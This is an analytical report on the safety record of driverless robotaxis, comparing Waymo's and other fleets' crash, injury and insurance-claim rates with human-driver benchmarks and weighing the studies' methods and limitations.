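*Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covers Waymo's first 7.1 million rider-only miles, up to October 2023. Its abstract gives 0.41 any-injury crashes per million miles, 85% fewer than the 2.80 for human drivers, though Jang cites the paper for a reduction of 80%. Waymo had only three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 20, so the 95% interval for the reduction is wide, from 56% to 97%. Waymo also had 55% fewer police-reported crashes, which are more common than injury crashes, at 2.1 per million miles against 4.68. Comparisons that included any property damage gave mixed results, and the team advised caution about them.

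The same team's second paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into eleven types. According to Jang, intersection crashes had the largest reduction. Figures for other distances come from Waymo's own releases. Highways News' *Waymo publishes data suggesting its robotaxis are almost four times safer* describes one at 22 million miles, and Waymo (2026) published another in March.

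| Rider-only miles | Fewer any-injury crashes | Fewer airbag crashes | Fewer serious-injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | 85% | – | – |
| 22 million | 73% | 84% | – |
| 71.1 million | – | 71% | – |
| 170 million | 82% | 83% | 92% |
| 271.3 million | 82% | 82% | 95% |

The advantage held as the mileage grew 38-fold, though it varied somewhat early on, when the counts were small. Each row includes all the miles in the rows above it. But since the cumulative figure stayed at 82% as the mileage grew from 170 million to 271 million, the figure for the newest 100 million miles must also have been close to 82%.

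The last two rows both work out to about three serious-injury crashes in total, so the driverless cars seem to have had none in the first half of 2026, when human drivers would have had about 21. The driverless count may still rise as outstanding police reports arrive.

The percentages are not strictly comparable over time because in March 2025 Waymo began counting injuries of unknown severity and weighting the benchmark by location (Waymo, 2025). Waymo's injury rate is now 0.67, up from 0.41 in the first paper, and the human benchmark is 3.77, up from 2.80. Waymo's current rate is still 76% below the old benchmark, so the changes in method explain little of its advantage.

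A growing fleet has more crashes in total. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025. The company's collision rate fell from 57 per million miles in 2023 to under 6 in 2026. The county had 186 Waymo crashes in 2026 up to early October. The Waymo was stationary in 82 of them, and just over 80% of the 186 caused no apparent injury. For California as a whole, the collision rate in the third quarter was the lowest of the seven quarters on record, according to Hubbard.

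### The Insurance Institute's study

The strongest check on Waymo's figures comes from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the full paper behind IIHS's July 2026 announcement. The researchers started with 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024, and removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They reviewed 736 crashes after excluding incidents that happened off public roads, had a human driving, or were not really crashes, along with two that had incomplete descriptions.

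Three researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash, imagining the car without its expensive sensors or the company name on its side. At least two of them had to agree, and they discussed the cases where no two did. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and counted the maybes against the robotaxis. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these 159 crashes.

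The researchers used judgement because simpler tests would be unfair to robotaxis. A minor collision can break a sensor that costs more than the police-reporting threshold. Towing is also a poor measure of severity, because companies tow cars that cannot resume driving themselves, even if the damage is slight. Jang found 791 crashes in the federal files in which only the automated car needed a tow, compared with 159 in which only the other vehicle did.

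The IIHS team compared Waymo's 64 crashes over 50 million miles with human drivers' police-reported crash involvements, about 900,000 over 222 billion miles. Both sets of figures exclude freeways.

| Urban area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Crashes per million miles, Waymo | Same, human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
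| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The overall reduction is 68%, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. The human total weights each city by its human mileage, but Waymo's miles are distributed differently across the cities. Weighting the cities by Waymo's miles instead gives a reduction of 67%.

The 4% increase in Austin comes from two crashes in about half a million miles, too few to show that Waymo drives worse than humans there. Its true crash rate in the city could be anywhere between an eighth of the human rate and nearly four times the human rate. Waymo's own figures for Austin now cover 21 million miles and show large reductions in injury and airbag crashes.

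Teoh and colleagues found an 81% reduction in injury crashes across all four cities, almost the same as Waymo's 82%. They counted only 14 such crashes, and seven more were of unknown severity. If every crash of unknown severity, for both driverless cars and human drivers, had involved an injury, the reduction would be 75%.

Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles hit them from behind 40% less often, though that result falls just short of statistical significance. Sudden braking by robotaxis could cause more of these crashes, but the study found no sign of an increase. The study also found no reduction in crashes with cyclists, but that result was based on only three crashes. Waymo's later count of 9 injury crashes with cyclists, against an expected 65, is much better evidence.

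### Why the San Francisco figures differ

Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, while IIHS found 35% fewer crashes. Most of this gap arises because the 35% covers every crash that a person would report to the police, not just those that cause injuries. For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues found a rate in San Francisco of 0.31 per million miles for Waymo and 1.27 for human drivers, a 76% reduction. Chance also matters, because with 25 crashes of all severities, the 95% interval for the 35% reduction runs from 4% to 58%.

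San Francisco's records also seem to be missing some of human drivers' minor crashes. Injury crashes make up 53% of police-reported crashes there, compared with 43% in Los Angeles, 41% in Austin and 29% in Phoenix. Phoenix's share is low partly because Arizona's reporting threshold is $300 of damage instead of $1,000, but San Francisco and Los Angeles follow the same state rules. If police around San Francisco record fewer minor crashes, the human crash rate is too low and Waymo's advantage looks smaller than it is. Streetsblog SF's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) also warns that the 35% may reflect inconsistent reporting.

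In Waymo's benchmark, the injury rate for human drivers is 6.71 per million miles, more than five times the IIHS figure. Correcting for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of 1.47. The remaining factor of about 3.6 comes from the choice of human drivers. The IIHS benchmark covers the whole urbanized area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo's covers the streets where its cars drive most, which are roughly within San Francisco County.

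Dense city streets probably explain much of that factor, but errors in the mileage data may contribute. In the federal figures that IIHS used, human mileage around San Francisco rose from 8.2 billion miles in 2023 to 10.5 billion in 2024, while crashes fell slightly. The IIHS team suspects an error or a change in state reporting. It kept the figures and found that they did not alter the main conclusions.

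Waymo's benchmark is more relevant, because someone choosing between a robotaxi and a human driver in central San Francisco faces the risks of those streets. But replacing Waymo's San Francisco benchmark with the IIHS one, after the same correction for unreported crashes, would lower the overall reduction in injury crashes from 82% to 71%.

### Company authorship

Waymo employees wrote both papers in the series and maintain the public figures, and the company benefits from good results. The papers were peer reviewed, and Waymo publishes its mileage by location and the identifier of every federal crash report it counts, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. ArenaEV's *Autonomous EVs outperform human drivers according to Waymo safety data* cites Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan, who considers the mileage sufficient for a direct comparison and notes that the results agree across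 cities.

Outside researchers still rely on Waymo for two things. One is the mileage, which IIHS took from the company. The reported mileage would have to be more than five times the true figure for Waymo's injury rate to equal the human one.

The other is the crash descriptions, which the companies write themselves. In 26 crashes, the damage showed that the automated car had run into the other vehicle, but Jang's language model identified this from the description in only seven. Descriptions also leave out facts that the companies enter elsewhere on the form, such as the presence of police. This affects the IIHS study because its researchers judged most crashes from the descriptions.

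One way to test the IIHS result is to count crashes that involved the police instead of those judged reportable. The federal data record police involvement in 68% of the crashes that the researchers judged reportable, 42% of those they judged possibly reportable and 16% of the rest. If Waymo's driverless crashes follow the same pattern, about 83 involved the police, compared with the 64 that IIHS counted, and the overall reduction would be 59% instead of 68%. Selective crash descriptions could therefore have made the IIHS reduction look somewhat larger than it was. They affect Waymo's injury and airbag counts less, because those come mainly from coded fields.

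### Unreported human crashes

The correction for unreported injuries applies a national estimate to a few cities. Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between places and that it cannot easily calculate a confidence interval for the correction. Without the correction, the overall reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to 74%. In Los Angeles, where the reduction is smallest, it would fall from 65% to 49%.

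An uncertain correction is more accurate than none, because companies report injuries much more completely than human drivers do. The results for airbags and serious injuries do not use the correction, and their reductions are at least as large.

### Empty cars

A robotaxi may have nobody aboard to injure in a crash, while a human-driven car always has at least a driver. Teoh and colleagues found nobody aboard in 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes. Of those 31, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the crashes with someone aboard. Jang found a similar pattern among the more severe crashes of all companies, and estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference in how often driverless and human crashes injure someone.

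Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to people outside its cars, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Both points are correct, but counting people outside the cars does not remove the effect of empty cars on the injury rate. If Waymo's empty cars had injured people as often per crash as its occupied ones did in the IIHS sample, its injury rate would be about 38% higher, and the reduction would be 75% instead of 82%. Jang's figures imply a larger adjustment, to about 72%. Both adjustments are rough, because trips with passengers may differ from empty trips in route, speed and time of day.

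Having fewer people at risk benefits public health, but it is not evidence of better driving. Robotaxis' empty trips can also cancel out this benefit if they add enough traffic.

Dropping the correction for unreported crashes, using the IIHS rate for San Francisco and raising Waymo's injury rate by 38% to account for empty cars together leave a reduction of about 40%. Each of these choices is deliberately unfavourable to Waymo, so the true figure is probably much closer to 82%. Airbag crashes are the better measure for anyone who distrusts the injury figures, because the correction and empty cars don't affect them and the reduction hardly depends on San Francisco.

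### Drunk and distracted drivers in the average

Streetsblog SF considers the human standard too low, and the benchmark does include drunk and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues reply that it reflects how people drive on average, but they accept that how well people could drive is also a legitimate standard. Nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers in these cities, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

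To match Waymo's injury rate, careful, sober drivers would need 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than the average driver. Impaired and careless drivers would then have to account for at least 82% of all drivers' involvements in injury crashes, even if they drove almost no miles. That is hard to believe, because careful drivers are also involved in crashes when drunk drivers hit them. If Waymo's true reduction were only 40%, as in the pessimistic calculation, careful drivers might well match its robotaxis.

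Driverless cars can also be compared with professional drivers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared Waymo's early driverless service in San Francisco with human drivers for Uber and other ride-hail services, and found a lower crash rate for Waymo. The data covered only about one million driverless miles, too few to draw conclusions about injuries. The human average also includes older cars with fewer safety features, and insurance claims allow a closer comparison with newer cars.

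### Freeways, fast roads and snow

All these results apply to surface streets. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the period that IIHS studied, and in late November 2026 Waymo's public figures still excluded freeway driving. The company says it has too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison and will report them separately once it has enough. It has accumulated those miles more slowly because of interruptions in service. Freeway service stopped for more than two months before resuming at the end of July, Hubbard reports, and it paused again in November after California's ban.

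The surface-street results are weak evidence of how Waymo's cars would perform on freeways. Intersection, pedestrian and cyclist crashes, which are rare on freeways, account for 63% of the injury crashes that Waymo's cars avoided. Freeways also have many cars following one another at speed, and Waymo's advantage is smallest in front-to-rear crashes. About 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the IIHS cities happened on freeways, which the surface-street results don't cover.

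Even off the freeway, Waymo's crashes tend to happen on slower roads than human drivers' do. Teoh and colleagues found that 48% of Waymo's crashes were on roads with a limit of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Slow streets have more pedestrians and junctions, but crashes on fast roads do more damage, so the difference could make Waymo look either worse or better in the comparison. Determining which would require mileage by speed limit, which is not available.

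The lack of snow limits where the results apply, but it does not bias the comparison, because the human drivers in these cities also drove in almost no snow. The evidence on rain is also thin. Only two of Waymo's 64 crashes in the IIHS study happened on wet roads, a share similar to that of human drivers, and nobody can calculate a crash rate from them without knowing how many miles the cars drove in the rain.

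## Insurance claims and reconstructed crashes

A self-driving fleet that is safer than the average human driver could still be less safe than a sober driver in a modern car. No separate crash rate exists for sober drivers, but insurers know which cars are new, and engineers can simulate an attentive driver.

### The Swiss Re studies

Swiss Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), has worked with Waymo on two studies of third-party liability claims. In such a claim, someone demands compensation from a driver they hold responsible for damage or injury. Waymo supplied its claims and mileage, and Swiss Re supplied claims against private cars insured in the zip codes where Waymo operated.

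Waymo (2023) announced that the first study covered 3.8 million driverless miles in San Francisco and Phoenix, with no bodily-injury claims. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* reports 0.78 property-damage claims per million miles for Waymo and 3.26 for human drivers. Over those miles, that works out to three claims, compared with about twelve for human drivers.

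The second study covered 25.3 million miles in four cities. Its human benchmark came from over 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles, according to Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024). The study also compared Waymo with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have features such as automatic emergency braking and blind-spot warning. In the table, the expected claims for newer cars are calculated from the published percentages, and the 95% intervals are exact Poisson intervals, with the human rate treated as known.

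| Claims over 25.3 million miles | Waymo | Expected, all cars | Reduction | Expected, newer cars | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% (78–95%) | about 64 | 86% (73–94%) |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92% (72–99%) | about 20 | 90% (64–99%) |

Newer cars had roughly a fifth fewer claims than cars in general, a gain of about 0.1 nines. Waymo's gain over cars in general was about 0.9 nines for property damage and 1.1 for injuries. Modern safety features, along with any other differences in who drives newer cars, therefore closed only a small part of the gap with Waymo. The newest cars in the comparison are now five years old, though, and today's may do somewhat better.

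Both injury claims were still open when Waymo published the results, and people sometimes file claims long after a crash. Three more injury claims would have lowered the 92% reduction to 81%. The study also covers less than a tenth of the miles the fleet has now driven. The first study has passed peer review, but Waymo still lists the second as under review.

### What claims add and what they miss

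Crash counts include both crashes in which another car hits a robotaxi waiting at a red light and crashes in which the robotaxi runs the light. Liability claims depend on who was responsible, so they mostly leave out the first kind. This probably explains why Waymo's reduction in injury claims is larger than its 82% reduction in injury crashes. When front-to-rear crashes, in which another vehicle usually hits the Waymo, are excluded, the reduction in injury crashes is 89%, close to the reduction in injury claims.

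Claims also avoid two weaknesses of the crash comparisons, which depend on police reports and on Waymo's descriptions of its crashes. The person making the claim is usually outside the company and has money at stake.

Waymo concludes from the second study that it had no responsibility for the vast majority of its cars' collisions. Crashes do far outnumber claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) compares about 5.4 federally reported crashes per million miles in a recent period with 0.43 claims per million miles in the Swiss Re study, or one claim for every 12 or 13 crashes. But many of those crashes were probably too minor to prompt a claim, so the ratio doesn't show how often Waymo was blameless.

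Tilia Gode, Waymo's head of risk and insurance, told NBC Bay Area that claims are "not a perfect metric", because insurers pay some of them for reasons other than responsibility. An insurer may settle a doubtful claim because fighting it would cost more. Human drivers also sometimes pay cash to fix a dent to keep their premiums down, which lowers the human claim rate and makes Waymo's advantage look smaller.

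Other harm never leads to a liability claim. For example, a driver who hits a tree and hurts only himself has nobody to claim against. Waymo has very few single-vehicle crashes, so leaving them out probably understates its advantage too.

The human mileage is less certain than Waymo's. *Initial Indications* warns that the first study's estimates of insured drivers' annual mileage may be inaccurate. In the second study, the human and Waymo property-damage rates would be equal only if the true human mileage were almost nine times the figure used. The location of the human driving is also approximate, because a car insured in central San Francisco is sometimes driven in the suburbs and on freeways.

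Neither headline comparison covers the cost of claims, since a bruise and a death each count as one bodily-injury claim. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that NAMIC, an American insurers' association, wants credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses, and on repair costs, before insurers set different rates for automated and human-driven miles. Lawsuits may affect claim costs more than repairs do. *Autonomous vehicle insurers fear nuclear verdicts despite safer roads* (Insurance Business, 2026) reports a leading underwriter's warning that fewer injuries may not reduce liability losses in American courts, given the risk of "nuclear verdicts", or exceptionally large jury awards. A high premium for a robotaxi fleet is therefore not evidence that its cars crash often.

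### How insurers can price a new area

*Waymo partners with Allianz on insurance ahead of European robotaxi rollout* (Browning, 2026) reports that Waymo is preparing to launch in Germany and that Allianz Partners will develop fleet insurance, liability cover and claims handling for it. An insurer in this position has to set a price before the fleet has any local claims, so it must decide how much to rely on the fleet's record in cities such as Phoenix or San Francisco.

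Actuaries have a standard method for this, called credibility theory. It estimates a city's risk by combining the city's own record with the average for all cities:

estimate = *Z* × own rate + (1 − *Z*) × average rate, where *Z* = *w* ÷ (*w* + *K*)

Here *w* is the number of miles driven in the city. *K* increases with the chance variation in crash counts within a city and decreases as the true differences between cities grow. A city's own record therefore gets more weight as its miles accumulate, and that weight grows faster when the true differences between cities are large.

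Jang applied this method to 648 Waymo crashes, including those that other drivers caused, in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026, over an estimated 116 million miles. The paper proposes the method and doesn't describe what insurers currently do. Phoenix had 2.90 crashes per million miles, against 5.59 for the four cities together. With 47 million miles, Phoenix's own record got a weight of only 0.46, so its estimated rate was 4.37. Austin's record, with 7 million miles, got a weight of 0.12. These weights imply a *K* of about 56 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive in a city before its local record got a weight of 0.5.

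In a new city *w* is zero, so the basic formula returns the average. Jang tried to improve on this by training a model to measure how similar cities are from their road layouts, population density, past fatal crashes and other features. By this measure, Boston resembles San Francisco, and Denver resembles Austin and Phoenix. The predictions were still very uncertain. The 95% interval for Denver ran from 0.2 to 3.9 crashes per million miles, and the one for Miami ran from 0.05 to 11.3, a factor of more than 200.

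The middle estimates are all near 1, which looks too low because none of the four existing cities had a rate below 2.9. They are probably low because the paper's formula for a new city leaves out the effect of the software version. In the fitted model, that effect multiplies the rate by about six for the version involved in nearly all the crashes.

It's also unclear whether similarity between cities helps predict crashes. When Jang hid one city and predicted its crashes from the other three, the similarity measure did no better than treating the cities as interchangeable. Simulated data suggested that even if similarity did help, detecting the benefit reliably would take about twelve cities. The wide intervals reflect this lack of evidence and are no reason to think driverless cars do worse in new places.

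### Replaying fatal crashes in Chandler

Waymo's fleet has been involved in too few deaths for a comparison with human drivers, so its researchers studied past fatal crashes involving human drivers. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, started with every fatal crash between 2008 and 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, a Phoenix suburb where Waymo already offered driverless rides. They excluded crashes in situations that Waymo's cars would not face, such as those outside the cars' operating area and conditions (Waymo, *Replaying real life*, 2021).

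For each of the 72 remaining crashes, the team reconstructed how the people and vehicles had moved and simulated the crash as it happened. They then replaced one driver in the simulation with Waymo's software. Many of the crashes involved two vehicles, so they simulated the software in each role separately, for a total of 91 simulations, according to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Waymo suggests its self driving cars could have prevented fatal crashes*.

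In some simulations the software replaced the initiator, the driver whose action set off the crash, for example by running a red light. It avoided all of these crashes without an urgent evasive manoeuvre. Much of this success comes from obeying traffic law, because a car that stops at the red light doesn't create the emergency. By the rule of three, even a perfect result in 72 crashes could not rule out a failure rate of 4%.

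When the software replaced the responder, the other party to the crash, it prevented 82% of the crashes. This is a harder test because somebody else still makes the original mistake. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that the software avoided or reduced the severity of every crash except those in which another vehicle hit it from behind. That includes all 20 simulations with a pedestrian or cyclist. Waymo's later record on the road is similar, with very large reductions in crashes at intersections and a much smaller reduction in front-to-rear crashes.

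Any such simulation has to make assumptions about the other road user. A drunk driver who ran a red light would probably have run it whichever car was coming, but a pedestrian who misjudged a speeding car might have crossed at a different moment in front of a slower one. Timing also matters, because a car that keeps to the speed limit reaches the junction later than the speeding driver it replaces, and could miss the other vehicle just because of the delay. The researchers therefore developed a new method to align the simulated car with the original crash.

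Perception is harder to reproduce because the original crashes left no record of what a Waymo's cameras, radar and laser scanners would have detected. A simulation has to assume how early and accurately the system would have noticed the danger. If that assumption is too optimistic, for example about how soon the system would notice a pedestrian in dark clothes at night, the simulation will count as avoided some crashes that a real Waymo would have had.

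A larger limitation is that the Chandler set includes only crashes that human drivers failed to avoid. The set can show which of these the software would prevent, but not whether the software would cause new crashes in situations that people handle easily.

### An attentive driver for comparison

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) argues that the benchmark should reflect a safe driver, and that comparing only with "drivers at their worst" is not enough. Waymo's researchers later built a computer model of a safe driver, which they call NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". The model takes as long to react as an alert person would, but it is never drunk, tired or looking away. No real driver is this consistent, so the model is a harder standard than even a careful person.

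The team tested NIEON and Waymo's software as responders in the Chandler crashes. They left out crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind, since the driver in front can do little about those. They gave NIEON the same speed and position as the Waymo at the start of each conflict. The test therefore measures only how well each one responds to a conflict, and excludes any benefit from the software avoiding conflicts in the first place.

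Waymo's software prevented 12 of the 16 collisions and NIEON prevented 10. Counting the collisions they made milder as well, the software reduced the estimated risk of serious injury by 93% and NIEON reduced it by 84%. A difference of two collisions out of 16 could easily be luck, so the test gives good reason to think the software is about as good as an always-attentive driver in these emergencies, but only weak reason to think it is better. NIEON's result also suggests that sober attention, starting from a sensible speed, would have prevented most of these collisions.

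Waymo ran these tests on its own software with its own simulator, so they are less independent than the claims studies, which involved an outside company and people with an interest in blaming Waymo.

### A simulated system that crashed far more than people

Driving software can also perform very poorly in simulation. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested Autoware, which is open-source driving software, in simulated traffic based on real driving data. The simulator makes dangerous events, such as a car cutting in, far more common than on real roads. It can still estimate a realistic crash rate if it corrects for this. For example, if dangerous cut-ins are a thousand times too common, each crash that follows from one counts as a thousandth of a crash.

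In about 6,000 simulated drives, Autoware's planner crashed 4.16 times per thousand miles, or once every 240 miles, even though it was given the true positions of everything around it and the state of the traffic lights. The study's figure for an average human driver is 1.86 crashes per million miles, so Autoware's crash rate was about 2,000 times as high.

That ratio is probably too high. The paper gives no source for the human figure, but it almost exactly matches the national rate of police-reported crashes. A fair comparison would count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, which lowers the ratio to about 1,300. Allowing for the crashes that human drivers don't report lowers it further, to about 600.

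The simulated crashes also include some that were mainly another driver's fault. In the one the paper describes in detail, a car cuts in front of Autoware, which brakes to a stop and then pulls away so slowly that the car behind runs into it. The researchers don't separate crashes by fault or severity, so it's unclear how many would have injured someone. They also don't report how often a simulated human driver would crash in Autoware's place, which would show whether the simulated traffic is more dangerous than real traffic.

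Such errors are unlikely to explain even a ratio of 600, so Autoware's planner was very probably much worse than a human driver in this traffic. The result is still poor evidence about learned systems, because Autoware's planner is largely hand-written and most of its trained models are in the perception software, which the test bypassed. The test does show that perfect perception isn't enough to make a car safe.

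Doing well in reconstructed crashes isn't enough to show that a driving system is reliable. Autoware can't be drunk or distracted by a phone, so it might avoid many of the fatal crashes in Chandler if it replaced the driver who caused them. But it could still crash every 240 miles in situations that people handle easily, and a collection of human crashes contains none of those situations. Only ordinary driving can reveal such failures. Waymo's cars in California recently averaged 166,000 miles between collisions of any kind.

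## The records of Cruise, Tesla, Zoox and Baidu

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from Waymo, so it may reflect one company's skill more than what learned driving systems can do in general. Four other companies have carried passengers with nobody at the controls. Cruise belonged to General Motors and has closed, Zoox belongs to Amazon, Tesla runs Robotaxi, and Baidu runs Apollo Go. For each company, the crash count, the mileage or both are missing or in doubt.

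| Fleet | Driverless miles | Crashes on the public record | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | no usable total | 50 police-reportable, 2021–2024 | mileage |
| Zoox | no usable total | 10 police-reportable, 2021–2024 | mileage |
| Tesla | 3.1 million to 18 October 2026 | 24 driverless, to September 2026 | conflicting injury counts |
| Apollo Go | an unknown part of 242 million | none | crashes and driverless mileage |

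Tesla has begun publishing its driverless mileage since the IIHS study. Before that, Waymo was the only American company that did so. Crash rates for Tesla's earlier driving, and any crash rates for Cruise or Zoox, are based on estimated mileage.

### Cruise and Zoox

Cruise ran driverless taxis in San Francisco and a few other cities until October 2023, when California suspended its permits after a crash that badly injured a pedestrian. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024.

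The 50 Cruise crashes, which happened with or without a supervisor in the car, are those that IIHS thought a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS found that human drivers around San Francisco have 2.40 such crashes per million miles, so they would drive about 21 million miles before having 50. At the higher human rate for all four cities in the study, they would drive about 12 million. Waymo had driven only 7.1 million rider-only miles by the month Cruise stopped. Unless Cruise drove far more than Waymo, counting Cruise's supervised tests, it probably crashed at least as often as people do. This estimate is rough, but it doesn't support the claim that every company with a driverless permit was already crashing less often than human drivers.

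Zoox's robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals. *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke and Fire* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the company recalled the software of all its cars in July 2026, and *感知系统缺陷导致车辆冲进火场，亚马逊召回105辆Zoox无人出租车* (IT之家, 2026) puts the number at 105. If each car drove roughly a thousand miles a week, as Waymo's do, the fleet would cover about 5 million miles a year. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have about 20 injury crashes over that distance but only one serious-injury crash. If Zoox published its mileage, a year of driving could therefore show whether its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, but not whether they prevent serious injuries.

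### Tesla's driverless miles

Tesla launched Robotaxi in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in the front seat. It began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026). *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that the driverless total rose from 380,000 miles in late July to more than one million by 3 September. By the end of September it was nearly 2 million miles, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026).

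Tesla's fleet still covers far fewer driverless miles than Waymo's. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's best week up to late October came to 558,000 miles, most of them in Austin, while Waymo averaged 3.90 million a week in the second quarter. Tesla also still uses monitors in some places. Motorhead notes that Tesla, unlike Waymo and Zoox, cannot yet offer paid driverless rides in California.

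On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari points out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company did not say whether this includes supervised driving. Tesla had reported about 3.1 million driverless miles by 18 October, and its best week before then was only a little over half a million. To reach 10 million driverless miles by 2 December, it would have had to average more than a million a week. The new total therefore can't safely be used to calculate a driverless crash rate.

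### How often Tesla's robotaxis crash

Motorhead counts 43 Tesla Robotaxi crashes in the federal reports up to September 2026, 19 with monitors aboard and 24 driverless. The 24 driverless crashes happened over 2 million miles, a rate of 12 per million. Waymo's rate under the same federal reporting rules was about 5.6 per million. Because Tesla's rate is based on only 24 crashes, its true rate could be anywhere from 1.4 to 3.2 times Waymo's.

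Tesla had three driverless crashes a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. The driverless cars had nine crashes in roughly their first 400,000 miles and 15 in the next 1.6 million, so the crash rate per mile fell by more than half. Motorhead describes the monthly increase as a surge and argues that crashes have grown faster than mileage, which is not true of the driverless cars. The counts are small, and late reports could still raise the figure for September.

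Several widely quoted estimates make Tesla look much worse than human drivers than the data justify. EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) counts 14 crashes over an estimated 800,000 monitored miles and compares that rate with one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles for human drivers. Electrek puts Tesla's rate at nine times the human one. But Tesla must report minor contacts that people never report to the police. By Electrek's count in autumn 2025, Waymo had one federal crash report for every 98,600 driverless miles, which by the same method would make it five times as dangerous as human drivers. IIHS matched the two sides properly and found that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers.

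EVXL's *Tesla's Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) acknowledges the mismatch and adjusts the human figure to one crash every 200,000 miles to account for unreported crashes. That figure still seems to count crashes rather than the vehicles involved in them. Human drivers are involved in one police-reported crash every 300,000 miles, or about every 150,000 if half go unreported. Tesla's monitored cars crashed two to three times as often as the 150,000-mile rate, though their count includes contacts too slight for human statistics. But a monitor was in the car for all of those miles, and nobody knows how many crashes the monitors prevented.

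### Tesla's injury record

Injuries allow a better comparison. Tesla's first Robotaxi safety report, published on 22 October, says that the company's cars had driven 3.1 million miles without injuring anyone, setting off an airbag, or hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. DoNews's *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), an automatically generated news brief, adds that Tesla expected human drivers to have nine injury crashes and four airbag crashes over the same distance.

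The federal reports conflict with Tesla's figure of zero. In those reports, Motorhead found a driverless crash in August or September that sent someone to hospital. Tesla may define injuries differently, or may leave out crashes in which a person was steering the car remotely. EVXL reports that Tesla amended a July 2025 crash report five months later to add minor injuries and a hospital visit. In February 2026 Tesla was redacting every crash description as confidential, while Waymo and Zoox published theirs. By November, Motorhead could read some of Tesla's descriptions.

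Even so, the result would hold if one injury were missing from the count. If Tesla's cars were as dangerous as its human benchmark, the chance of their having at most one injury crash would be only 0.1%, and the chance of at most three would be 2%. The benchmark doesn't look inflated, because Waymo's method would predict about ten injury crashes and seven airbag crashes for human drivers covering the same distance in Austin. But Robotaxi does not run between midnight and 6 a.m., and human crash rates are higher late at night, so the benchmark is somewhat too high if it covers the whole day.

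Tesla's driverless cars therefore probably injure people less often than average drivers do, although this evidence is much newer and less thoroughly checked than Waymo's. Their record is too short to show whether they injure people more or less often than Waymo's cars, because even at Waymo's current rate they would have had only about two injury crashes by 18 October.

The Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, joined the service on 3 September. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) counts eight crashes in roughly the Cybercab's first two months. Tesla's announced mileage total combines the Cybercab with the Model Y, so it can't be used to calculate the Cybercab's crash rate.

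### Crashes with a remote driver

Some of Tesla's robotaxi crashes happened while a remote operator was driving. Motorhead found five reports of such crashes, three of them since the monitors began to leave. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself before the operator took over. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes a Tesla filing that was formally classified as a remote operator collision. More than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021 contain no such case.

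These crashes are weak evidence of how well the software drives, but they affect how Tesla's mileage can be interpreted. Rider-only miles exclude remote steering, and Tesla filed all five crashes with its automated system marked as engaged. If its driverless total also includes remotely driven stretches, some of those miles were driven by humans, probably in the situations hardest for the software.

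### Tesla's figures for supervised driving

Tesla has far more data from private owners who use Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system with 1.74 million active subscriptions, according to 苏. In November 2025 the company said these drivers in North America went about 5 million miles between major collisions (O'Kane, 2025, *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*). Tesla now advertises nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers have.

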